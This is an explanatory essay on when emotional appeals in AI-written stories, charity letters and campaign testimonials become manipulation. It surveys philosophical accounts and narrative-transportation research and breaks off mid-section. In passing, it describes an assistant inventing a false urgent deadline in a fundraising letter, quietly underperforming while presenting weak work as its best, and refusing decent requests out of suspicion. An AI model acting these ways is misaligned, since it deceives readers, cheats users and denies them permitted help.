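# Emotional appeal and manipulation in AI-written stories and advocacy

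## Stories, emotional appeals and three requests to an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that write text on request. People use them for emails and summaries, but also for writing meant to move someone, such as a short story, an appeal for donations, a eulogy or a campaign speech. A moving text can do its reader good, for instance by making a distant famine feel real to someone who had never thought about it. It can also frighten or shame the same person into a decision that the facts do not support. Human writers have always had to tell when moving someone through a story respects that person's judgement and when it manipulates them. An assistant has to do this many times a day, usually with very little information about who will read the result.

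### Narrative, emotional appeal, advocacy and persuasion

A narrative is a text in which characters go through causally connected events over time. "The clinic closed in March" is a report, while "The clinic closed in March, so Ana drove her son ninety miles to each treatment and lost her job over the missed shifts" is a short narrative. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, argues that the events in good fiction should surprise readers as they happen and seem inevitable afterwards, a pattern Elkins calls narrative causation. This matters for persuasion because readers can mistake an ending that feels inevitable for evidence about the world, even though the writer chose it.

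An emotional appeal is an attempt to influence belief or action by arousing a feeling. It can be legitimate, as when a doctor truthfully tells a smoker something frightening, or illegitimate, as when a swindler invents a sick relative. Advocacy is writing whose purpose, open or hidden, is to win support for a cause, person or product. Persuasion, the broadest of these terms, is any attempt to change what people think or do through communication while leaving the decision to them. It needs neither a story nor a feeling, since someone can persuade with a table of figures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they have not agreed on a definition.

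People have long disputed whether feeling helps or spoils judgement. In the tenth book of *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates argue for banning most poetry from the ideal city, because the poet "awakens and nourishes and strengthens the feelings and impairs the reason". Socrates' most serious charge is that poetry harms even good people. They enjoy weeping with a tragic hero, since the sorrow is someone else's, and afterwards they find their own sorrow harder to master. Socrates does offer to let poetry return if its defenders can show that it is useful as well as pleasant. Plato's student Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, counted emotion as one of three means of persuasion, alongside the speaker's character and the argument itself. But he opened the same work by complaining about speakers who stir up pity or anger that has nothing to do with the facts of the case, which he compared to bending a carpenter's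 rule before measuring with it. The second book suggests one way to reconcile these passages. Aristotle there defined emotions as feelings that change people's judgements, and held that nobody can arouse anger without knowing, among other things, the grounds on which people get angry. Those grounds can be true or false, and relevant to the case or not. On this reading, a speaker may make a jury angry about a real wrong that the jury has to judge, but not about something else. Plato's Socrates does not make this distinction, and objects to strengthening the passions as such.

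### Three kinds of moving text

Fiction written to entertain is meant to be enjoyed, and readers may come to it partly for fear or grief. They don't have to believe the events happened, and the author wants nothing more from them.

Persuasive fiction also has invented events, but its author hopes to change how readers see the real world. For example, the book of *The Republic* in which Plato banishes the poets ends with the tale of Er, a soldier killed in battle who revives on his funeral pyre and describes how the dead suffer tenfold for every wrong they did. The tale follows a long argument for living justly and seems meant to support it.

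Advocacy that uses a story differs from both kinds of fiction because it presents its events, such as a child's illness or a voter losing her home, as real. These are sincere assertions, meaning statements that the author puts forward as true, so the author can lie in a way that a novelist cannot.

These categories can be hard to tell apart. A reader often cannot tell from the page whether a story about a landlord is meant to entertain or to win votes for rent control, and an assistant cannot always tell from the request. A story can also change category after it is written, since fiction becomes a false report once someone posts it without saying it is fiction.

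### Who asks for stories

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) provides the best public evidence on how people use assistants for fiction. It analyses 573,453 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, taken from the public dataset WildChat. The Allen Institute for AI collected them by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to users who agreed to have their conversations published. Gupta and colleagues used another language model to judge, from the first three exchanges of each conversation, whether the user was asking for fiction, which they defined broadly as anything imaginative, speculative or "not grounded in real-world facts". They checked the method against their own reading of 300 conversations. The model was right 97% of the time when it labelled a conversation fiction, and it found 94% of the fiction in that sample.

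By this count, 195,271 conversations, or 34%, involved a request for fiction. But 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of those conversations, and when the researchers kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%.

About half of the fiction (49%) was fanfiction, which borrows characters or settings from existing games, films and books, and 27% was sexually explicit; some was both. The median opening request was 103 words long, so many users had a fairly exact idea of what they wanted. Among the ten most prolific users, 85% of opening prompts repeated or nearly repeated an earlier one. Gupta and colleagues call some of the heaviest users "infinite story demanders". The most prolific of these began nearly the same scene, set in the world of the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, thousands of times over several months. Others were "story cyclers", who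 requested versions of one story for a while and then moved to another. One cycler had more than 900 conversations in eleven months, including dozens of versions of a time-travel romance about a news editor who wants to undo her parents' forced marriage.

It is doubtful how far this holds for other users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a larger release of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, found marked differences between the two groups of users, and warned against generalising from WildChat to the average chatbot user. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has newer data, covering 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations by adults in the United States between July 2025 and June 2026. The largest single subject is health, at one conversation in ten, so fiction is unlikely to make up anything close to a third. OpenAI's figures, reported by Rijo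 (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, put all writing at 21.4% of consumer requests in September 2026, including editing, translation and personal messages as well as fiction. Still, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users as early as 2025, so even a small share means many stories.

Requests for advocacy are harder to count. Before classifying conversations, Gupta and colleagues removed those containing words typical of non-fiction, including "email", so they probably excluded requests for fundraising emails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) lists developing marketing content among the work people bring to ChatGPT. None of these sources counts charity appeals or campaign testimonials separately, so their frequency remains a guess.

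### The user and the reader

Gupta and colleagues suggest that much of this fiction may never leave the conversation. They describe a "solipsistic reader-writer" who directs a story and then reads it, with no other person involved. But they say they do not know whether users share their stories, or with whom.

An assistant can wrong both the user, who asks for the text, and the reader, who receives it. When they are the same person, a request to be moved nearly settles whether the emotional appeal is acceptable, because someone who asks for a sad story has agreed to be sad. Compulsive use can still be a worry. Gupta and colleagues quote a Reddit user who described being "extremely addicted" to AI story generators and unable to stop after a week of generating scenes.

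The user's agreement covers less when someone else will read the text. A fundraiser who accepts a tear-jerking letter cannot accept it for the four thousand people on her mailing list. They are not part of the conversation, so they cannot correct a false detail or ask what the writer left out, and they may not know that an assistant wrote the letter. The time-travel enthusiast in WildChat also asked for a "fake article" about a McDonald's milkshake that causes mass food poisoning. The article is a joke between that user and the chatbot, but if it were posted online without explanation, it would give strangers false information about a real company.

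Users need protecting as well as readers. An assistant wrongs the user if it refuses a decent request out of suspicion, lectures a grieving person who wanted help with a eulogy, or quietly writes a weaker text than it could and presents it as its best work. It can wrong both the user and the reader by inventing a touching detail that the user takes for fact, signs and sends.

Part of what a speaker owes an audience is what Aristotle called goodwill. He wrote that speakers with good sense and good character can still fail to recommend the best course because they lack goodwill towards their hearers. An assistant works for the user, but its words may affect someone else, and goodwill towards the user does not guarantee goodwill towards that reader.

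### Three requests

Three invented requests show how this applies in ordinary cases. All are for short texts of a page or two. Elkins finds that current models still struggle to write compelling long fiction, and warns that a system that mastered fiction's emotional patterns could be used for manipulation at scale. But Elkins also reports that in experiments GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, already produced short pieces with emotional force.

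**A charity letter built on one child's story.** A fundraiser wants a letter to past donors that follows a single sick child from diagnosis to treatment. The assistant can't tell from the request whether the child is real or a composite of several children, or, if she is real, whether her family has agreed to the letter. It also can't tell whether her case is typical of the children the charity treats, or whether a donation would help her or only others like her. Fundraisers tend to supply fewer facts than a moving letter needs. In the WildChat time-travel story, the chatbot turned a 182-word prompt into a 679-word story, adding a quivering voice and narrowed eyes that the user had never mentioned. Those additions were welcome because the user had asked for fiction, but in a letter about a real child they would be claims about her. Donors may also be easier to sway because they are deciding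 about somebody else's life. Aristotle thought that judges who rule on other people's affairs tend to surrender to the speakers, whereas citizens who vote on their own vital interests are better able to guard against irrelevant appeals.

**A short story about a parent who changes her mind on vaccination.** The request does not say whether she comes to accept vaccines or to refuse them. The user might be a novelist, a parent working through a quarrel with a sister, a health department or a group that campaigns against vaccines, and the intended readers could be anyone from the user alone to every family in a school district. The story's events are invented, but a statement in it about how often a vaccine causes harm could still be accurate or badly wrong, and readers may remember it. If the mother changes her mind because her child falls ill, it is the author who chose to make the child ill.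 Whether readers absorbed in a story keep that in mind is a question for psychologists, who call such absorption narrative transportation.

**A first-person testimonial for a ballot measure.** A user asks for 200 words in the voice of a nurse who supports a ballot measure, a proposed law or policy on which citizens vote directly. The user may be a nurse who has the experience but lacks the time or confidence to write about it. The user may instead work for the campaign and have a real nurse ready to read, correct and sign the draft, much as a politician signs off a speechwriter's work. Or there may be no nurse, and the user may want thirty more testimonials tomorrow, each in a different voice. The opening request could be identical in all three cases, so the assistant can't tell from it whether the nurse exists. A testimonial's force comes from the person giving it. Aristotle thought the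 speaker's character was almost the most effective means of persuasion, and he counted witnesses among the things a speaker finds and uses rather than makes up. If there is no nurse, the assistant is inventing the witness as well as writing the testimony.

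## Deciding what counts as manipulation

Whether the charity letter or the invented nurse would manipulate anyone depends partly on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of identification, which influences are manipulative, from the question of evaluation, when and why manipulation is wrong. With this distinction, a reader can conclude that a text is manipulative but acceptable, or that it isn't manipulative but is wrong for another reason, such as cruelty.

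Philosophers have given at least eight answers to the question of what counts as manipulation, and an invented example helps to compare them. A health department makes a one-minute film with real footage of a man with throat cancer speaking through a hole in his neck and a surgeon lifting a blackened lung out of a steel dish. Viewers already know that smoking causes cancer, so they learn nothing new, but the film frightens many of them and some quit.

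### Bypassing reason

The simplest account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. This best fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes cinema-goers want a Coke. (The real effects are almost certainly far smaller.) Taken literally, the definition misses most of what people call manipulation. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, gives the example of a father who wants his grown child to visit him and brings up the years he spent raising the child and how little time he may have left. The father wants his child to think about this, so he is not bypassing the child's reasoning.

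*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives a counterexample to each of several versions of the idea that manipulators interfere with reasoning rather than bypass it. In one version, the manipulator creates a state of mind that disrupts thinking, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill that really serves to entrench their power. The counterexample is a doctor who wants a very ill ninety-year-old to turn down a treatment, so he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, instead of that 90% do. He manipulates her by exploiting a bias she already had, without disrupting her thinking.

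Gorin argues that manipulation need not keep a person's reasoning from serving their own ends. In one example, James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who believes that life without God would not be worth living. James gives him the strongest arguments for atheism, and Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself. Given what Jacques believed, his reasoning worked as it should. A critic could reply that Jacques was wrong about what makes life worth living and that James exploited the error, so Gorin's last cases don't involve error. In one of them, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He spends those months earning the friend's trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks the good advice was itself manipulative, though one could object that the man was only preparing to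 manipulate. If Gorin is right, a writer can manipulate readers using only true sentences and valid arguments.

### The dilemma about emotion

A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation, covers more than almost anyone would call manipulation. It includes the father's guilt trip, but also graphic warnings about smoking or texting while driving, which can work without telling anyone anything new. It also includes appeals to the Golden Rule, since a parent who asks a child "How would you feel if she took your toy?" is appealing to the child's feelings. The Stanford entry adds the example of dressing up for a job interview, which gives the employer almost no evidence of what the applicant is usually like.

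The alternative is to treat emotion as part of reason. In *Visual Gut Punch* (2013), an article on graphic warning labels, the legal scholar Ellen Goodman argues that "reaching for the heart" does not by itself bypass reason. Noggle (1996), drawing on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, explains in *Manipulative Actions* that people know far more than they can attend to at once, and that emotions help select what they notice, as fear does when a tornado is coming. A smoker may have known the death rates for twenty years without thinking of them while lighting a cigarette. If the film makes her think of them, she may reason better, even though she has learned no new facts.

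But the officials with the security bill also used fear to direct attention. The definition was meant to separate fair emotional appeals from unfair ones. If emotion can be part of reason, asking whether an appeal engages reason is not enough to do that.

Some writers accept that the line will be blurred. Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection, and he leaves that term vague on purpose. One of his milder cases involves storytelling. In the television series *Mad Men*, the advertising man Don Draper sells Kodak's executives a campaign for a slide projector by showing them photographs of his own once-happy family and talking about nostalgia. He tells no obvious lie, though Sunstein notes that he mistranslates the word's Greek root. Sunstein considers it a common mark of manipulation that people later justifiably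 feel betrayed.

In *Between Reason and Coercion*, Blumenthal-Barby (2012) drops the word "manipulation" and calls everything between argument and force "nonargumentative influence". She judges each case by its effect on autonomy and by the relationship between the people involved. She asks whether the influence blocks or burdens anyone's options, and whether people know that someone is trying to influence them and by what means. She also asks how they would feel about it if they knew, and what they could reasonably expect from a doctor, a friend or a government. An assistant could ask these questions about a draft without first defining manipulation, although it often knows too little about the readers to answer them.

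### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as "hidden influence" in *Online Manipulation* (2018). An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily notice it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulators target weaknesses in how people make decisions. Their definition fits an online shop that works out when a customer is lonely and times its advertisements to match.

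It doesn't fit open tactics well. People usually notice when someone nags them or tries to make them feel guilty. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign. In it, a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice insinuates that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, would probably start a nuclear war. Critics often cite the advertisement as a textbook case of political manipulation, but viewers could hardly have missed that it was trying to scare them.

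Radim Belohrad argues that manipulation requires a hidden motive rather than hidden influence, and that manipulators always pretend to have intentions they don't have. This describes Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while trying to destroy him, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone and is open about wanting one.

Susser and colleagues also argue that hidden influence undermines autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock reply that people can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates them, so a claim that they have lost autonomy needs separate evidence.

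### Trickery

In a 1996 article, Noggle compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts another person's psychological levers of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. People's strongest desire should be for what they think they have most reason to do. An emotion should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this account, manipulating people means trying to move one of their levers away from its ideal setting.

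In one of the article's examples of manipulation, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry at her when only disappointment is appropriate. In another, Jack wants to spend the holidays with his own family, so he reminds his partner Jill that her employer may lay people off, hoping that she will be too anxious to argue. Jill has good reason to worry about her job, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. In a third, a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads. However, Noggle does not consider it manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight. The same method can be manipulative or not, depending on whether the speaker means to move the listener away from an appropriate response or toward one.

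Noggle measures that direction by the speaker's own standards. We judge lying the same way, since someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. By this standard, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this, and adds that such a person may be doing something worse. Others, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard. Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point. Her definition (2014) adds that the victim must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against the victim's self-interest.

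Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers counterexamples. A politician makes sexist remarks because he expects his opponents to react angrily and thinks their anger will win him votes. Their anger is appropriate, so he hasn't moved their emotions away from the ideal, but he seems to have manipulated them. In another case, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Carola may be right to believe him and to be afraid.

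### Pressure and mistakes

Mark's threat fits an account of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The doctor has made it awkward to say no, without convincing or forcing him. The account is hard to apply to Iago, who never needs to press Othello, so most of its supporters say only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Joel Rudinow (1978) and others define manipulation as either pressure or trickery. This covers more cases but leaves it unclear what the two have in common.

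In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle says his 2025 book proposes that trickery and pressure both involve a mistake. Trickery works by giving people a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure works by getting them to act against their own better judgement, a failing that philosophers call akrasia. This theory is neater than defining manipulation as trickery or pressure, and it accounts for someone who gives in to a pushy salesman even though she knows she should refuse. It is less convincing about Carola. If she believes that Mark will hurt himself, eating a bad lunch may be her most sensible choice, in which case she has made no mistake. Shlomo Cohen, whose own theory appears below, doubts that pressure generally works through akrasia. He also asks whether the badness of a mistake can explain why people experience manipulation as a violation.

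### Reasons, and indifference to them

Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason may serve them as well as a good one, or better. She concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin pointed out that a good reason can also be more effective than a bad one, and that someone who cares only about effectiveness will then use it. He later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons (2018). This definition fits a candidate who argues well for whichever policies poll best and would argue just as well for the opposite ones.

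Massimo Renzo (2025) locates the failure in the person being manipulated. He argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The man who gives a friend honest advice in preparation for a lie is a hard case for Renzo, because the friend does the right things for the right reasons. Both definitions also leave open which reasons count. For example, a donor may have moral reasons to make a gift and financial reasons not to.

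Klenk looks instead at why the influencer chose the method. A method reveals reasons if it helps people recognise reasons they have and so makes them more likely to act on them. On his account, influence is free of manipulation only if the method reveals reasons and the influencer chose it for that purpose, and would have chosen a different method if it didn't. Klenk compares manipulators, who choose whatever works, to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true. Emotional appeals need not be manipulative, because a picture or a display of emotion can also reveal a reason. An honest persuader also doesn't have to care about the audience's wider goals. Klenk's example is a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine.

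The account explains why the cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level, the politician who makes sexist remarks, and Mark all seem manipulative. But it also seems to cover a man who flatters his wife to cheer her up after a bad day, which Blumenthal-Barby says most people would not call manipulation. Klenk accepts that lovers and parents often manipulate, and says much of it is harmless. This is consistent, but it means that knowing a text is manipulative no longer helps us much in deciding whether anyone should object to it.

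### A concept without a definition

Cohen argues in a 2025 book that no set of conditions covers every case of manipulation and nothing else. Cases resemble one another to different degrees, and the metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites them. The resemblance is stronger when the influencer intends to work on people in this way, gets into their heads, exploits their weaknesses, conceals what is going on, affects them in ways they don't want, or departs from what they would expect in the situation. None of these features is necessary, and manipulation has no sharp boundary.

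A clear case such as Iago has nearly all of these features, while a timetable has none. A theory like this is hard to refute with a counterexample, because an awkward case can always go somewhere in the middle. But the theory helps least with texts that have two or three of the features, which are the ones a writer is likely to be unsure about. To get around this, Barnhill suggests naming the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable.

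### The anti-smoking film

The table uses each account to judge the film and to derive something a writer could check in a draft. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since most of these philosophers did not discuss such a film.

| Account | Did the film's makers manipulate viewers? | What a writer would check |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, if viewers can still think about what they see; yes, if every non-rational influence counts | Can readers weigh the message for themselves? |
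| Hidden influence | No, if the film makes its source and aim obvious | Could readers easily notice how the text is trying to move them? |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Only if the makers think the fear exceeds the danger | Do I think these beliefs and feelings are warranted? |
| Trickery (Barnhill) | Probably not, even if the fear is excessive, since quitting is good for smokers | Does any distortion work against the reader's interests? |
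| Pressure | No, unless the film also shames smokers | Does the text punish a refusal with guilt or disapproval? |
| Mistake | No, if it helps smokers do what they already think best | Does the text work only if readers make a mistake? |
| Failure to track reasons | No, if the makers want viewers to quit because of the disease; possibly yes, if they rely on disgust alone | Will readers act for reasons that really support the action? |
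| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | It depends on why the makers chose this film | Would I cut the most effective passage if it showed readers no reason? |
| Cluster concept | Slightly, since the film works on a fear but does so openly and as viewers would expect | How many marks of manipulation does the text have, and how strong are they? |

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that nobody could learn by watching the film. Suppose two health departments broadcast the same film. One chose it after interviews showed that smokers knew the risks but seldom pictured them. The other tested twenty films, some of them misleading, and would have broadcast whichever one cut cigarette sales the most. On Klenk's account, only the second department manipulated its viewers, but on Noggle's 1996 account, neither did, provided both thought the fear was warranted.

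What viewers end up believing also matters. LSE's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* distinguishes a campaign that undoes the effect of tobacco marketing from one that puts a new manipulation in its place. Its example of the second is a campaign that convinces male smokers that smoking is certain to make them impotent. They may be healthier as a result, but they now believe something false. Under Noggle's 1996 account, such a campaign would be manipulative if its makers knew the belief was false, but under Barnhill's it might not be, because the false belief benefits the men.

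### Whose intention counts when a model writes

Several of these accounts require an intention. In Noggle's 1996 article, an action is manipulative if and only if the person means to lead someone astray. But Marcia Baron (2014) thinks it is enough to want a certain result and be reckless about how one gets it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne argues that this is manipulation even though Joan doesn't consciously intend it.

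It is unclear whether a language model intends anything in these philosophers' sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a simpler system, an algorithm that tests versions of a web page and keeps whichever gets more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. Such an algorithm could end up using guilt or false urgency without anyone having planned it. One could conclude that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Klenk's approach suggests that a system manipulates if nothing in the way it works reflects a concern with revealing reasons to people. Another possibility is that the fault lies with designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation.

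An AI-written letter involves at least a user, a model and a developer. Suppose a fundraiser asks for a letter that will make donors feel guiltier than the facts justify. On nearly every account, her intention makes this manipulation, and an assistant that complies helps her do it. The case is harder if she asks only for a moving letter, the model adds a false claim that the child needs the money by Friday, and she sends the letter without noticing. She meant no harm, the developer has never heard of the charity, and the model may have added the deadline only because fundraising letters often have one. If manipulation requires someone who means to mislead, nobody manipulated the donors, even though they gave money because of an emergency that did not exist.

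One reason Noggle tied manipulation to the speaker's intention is that speakers can examine their own intentions, and a rule against manipulation makes little sense if people can't tell when they are breaking it. This works less well for the letter, because no one party knows everything that matters. The fundraiser knows the child's circumstances, the model produced the wording, and the developer chose the training that made such wording likely. An indifference test suits this situation better, because it considers whether the wording would have changed if the facts had been different. For example, the model might still have written "by Friday" if the prompt had said that the treatment was already paid for. With a human writer one can only guess, but anyone can run a model again with the facts changed and compare the letters. The comparison would show whether the model's appeals depend on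 the facts. It would not show whether the model has intentions, but that is less useful to someone checking a draft. The user's stated purpose is still evidence, and so is a developer's decision to train a model on donations raised rather than on accuracy.

### When manipulation is wrong

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. A weaker view is that manipulation always counts against an action but that other considerations can outweigh it. On that view, the interrogator should use honest means if they would get him the location just as quickly.

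Baron takes the more flexible position that there is always a presumption against manipulation, but circumstances can outweigh or defeat it. In the bomb case, the lives at stake may outweigh the presumption, though the manipulation is still regrettable. The Stanford entry's examples of defeat are drama, which plays on the audience's emotions, and games, in which players misdirect their opponents. The manipulation in these cases isn't wrong at all, so a playwright has no reason to look for a less emotional way to make an audience weep.

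The entry doesn't explain why drama defeats the presumption. It's probably because audiences know what a play is and come to it to feel something. If so, the exemption covers only what the audience has agreed to. People who go to a play about a sick child have agreed to grieve for her, but not to be misled about how often a vaccine causes harm. The exemption also wouldn't cover a letter that presents the same child as real, because its readers didn't choose to watch a play.

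Other philosophers reject the presumption. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no relevant wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case, so manipulation as such does not count against an action. He also thinks much manipulation is useful, such as the small tactics people use to put a nervous guest at ease. Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates some other right. Sunstein defends something close to a presumption against manipulation on practical grounds. He argues that people usually know their own interests best, so a norm against manipulating them generally works well, though it can fail when the manipulator is well informed and cares about their welfare.

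The presumption is probably the better working rule for an assistant, even if Cohen is right about the theory. Cohen's harmless cases mostly involve people who can see each other's reactions and adjust, which an assistant writing for four thousand strangers can't do. But the presumption applies only to texts that really are manipulative, and people easily see manipulation in a text whose conclusion they dislike. The writer Sarah Skwire thought the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller had done something similar when they described many sales practices as manipulative. In her view, they inferred the manipulation from purchases they considered foolish, and this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. An assistant would make the same error if it judged the nurse's testimonial manipulative because it thought the ballot measure unwise.

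## Judging whether absorption in a story weakens reasoning

If manipulation means bypassing someone's reason, telling a story seems an obvious way to do it. A person absorbed in a novel can miss a knock at the door, and she might also fail to notice that a character's argument is bad. If absorption generally weakened readers' reasoning like this, every gripping story with a point would be somewhat manipulative, however honest its author. Psychologists and communication researchers have been testing this idea since the late 1990s. They have good evidence that stories change minds, but much weaker evidence that stories do so by stopping readers from thinking critically.

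### How a story could change a belief

In 1993 the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it and comes back slightly changed. Green and Brock (2000) built a theory of persuasion on this comparison in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They defined transportation as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on the events of a story.

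Suppose the mother in the vaccination story comes to accept vaccines after her son catches measles. The reader wants to know whether the boy will live, so she attends to the plot and stops noticing the room around her. She pictures the hospital ward and feels fear and pity, although she knows that no real child is ill. She may find herself thinking about how the mother could have prevented the illness, and may begin to see events as the mother sees them. Afterward, she thinks a little differently about vaccines. In practice these steps overlap, and researchers usually measure several of them together.

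The communication researcher Jonathan Cohen defined identification in 2001 as losing awareness of oneself and temporarily taking on a character's feelings and point of view. In their review *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) distinguish it from the related concept of transportation, since a thriller can grip a reader who takes nobody's side. Identification also differs from wanting to be like a character, as a child wants to be a superhero. Several experiments have found that identification can change attitudes.

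Green and Brock suggested several ways in which transportation might do the same. A vivid story resembles direct experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. Readers who grow fond of a character may give more weight to what she believes. Absorbed readers may also doubt less. Green and Brock drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people believe what they read by default and need extra effort to disbelieve it. An absorbed reader might be unable to make that effort, or unwilling to interrupt the story for it. Only this drop in doubt clearly threatens a reader's reasoning. A story that feels like first-hand experience of a measles ward could mislead her, but it could also give her something to reason with.

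### Green and Brock's experiments

To measure transportation, Green and Brock wrote a questionnaire of 15 statements, which readers rate from 1 to 7 after finishing a story, for a total score between 15 and 105. One statement is "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Others cover whether the story affected readers emotionally, whether their mind wandered (which lowers the score) and whether they had a vivid image of particular characters. No statement covers whether readers had doubts, so a link between absorption and doubt would be an empirical finding, not part of the definition.

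Most of the experiments used a nine-page true story, adapted from the surgeon Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death at a shopping mall. The average score was 74 for this story and 62 for a version in which a clown blowing bubbles makes her giggle instead.

In the first experiment, 97 students at Ohio State University read about the murder. Some were told it was a newspaper report and others that it was fiction. They then answered questions about matters the story implies but never states, such as how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. The more absorbed half thought violence more likely. They were also more willing to restrict patients' freedom, scoring 96 out of 120 against 87 for the less absorbed half, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.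 Labelling the story as fact or fiction made no consistent difference to absorption or beliefs, but about a third of the students could not correctly say which label they had seen. A third experiment, with 274 students, gave broadly similar results. When Green and Brock pooled the first three experiments, absorbed readers were closer to the story's implied view on every belief measured.

Green and Brock checked whether people who already feared malls found the story more absorbing. They had recorded the beliefs of 50 students five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a fourth experiment, with 258 students and a gentler story about a boy and his dog stranded on the ice, they tried to change absorption by telling some readers to look for words too difficult for a nine-year-old. These readers were less absorbed (59 against 64) and agreed less with the story's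 message about loyalty. This is the best evidence in the paper that absorption causes the change in beliefs. But looking for difficult words might also weaken a story's influence in other ways, for instance by leaving readers less time to think about what happens in it.

The second experiment, with 69 students, measured criticism most directly. After the other questionnaires, Green and Brock asked the students to go back through the story and circle any "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled about 4 on average, and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11. Green and Brock concluded that absorbed readers are less likely to doubt.

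That result is suggestive, but the cause could run the other way, since noticing an implausible detail is likely to make a reader less absorbed. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students who read about a gay man at his college fraternity reunion, those who were more absorbed also found the story more realistic, which fits either explanation. The students circled false notes after they had finished reading, when they had just been told to look for faults, so the task can't show what they failed to notice while they were absorbed.

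Green and Brock had first tried a more direct method, asking readers to list the thoughts they had while reading. In ordinary persuasion experiments, researchers sort such thoughts into those for and against the message. But these students wrote comments such as "Horrifying", or that the sister would be scarred for life, which the researchers could not code as agreement or disagreement with a policy on psychiatric patients. It is hard to tell whether a story has suppressed readers' objections when it makes no argument they could object to.

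### The extended elaboration likelihood model

The most influential explanation of why absorbed readers might object less builds on Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking through a message's arguments in light of what one already knows. People who are willing and able to do this judge a message by the quality of its arguments, so strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. Other people rely on shortcuts, such as how expert the speaker seems.

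Michael Slater and Donna Rouner extended the model to stories in 2002. They argued that people following a story's plot and characters are not assessing a case, so they do less counterarguing (raising objections to a message while reading or hearing it). On this view, stories should have their greatest advantage with people who disagree with the message, because those people would otherwise raise the most objections.

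Absorbed readers might raise fewer objections for several reasons, as Oschatz and Marker (2020) explain in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*. A reader may not realise that anyone is trying to persuade her, or may trust a character she feels close to. She may be too busy following the plot to examine a claim, or able to examine it but unwilling because finding faults would spoil her enjoyment. The difference matters for the ethics of storytelling because a reader who can't assess a claim has temporarily lost an ability, while one who puts off assessing it until the end of the chapter has not, even though neither raises objections.

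### What the pooled experiments found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. To compare results from different scales, researchers often express each result as a standardised effect size, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations.

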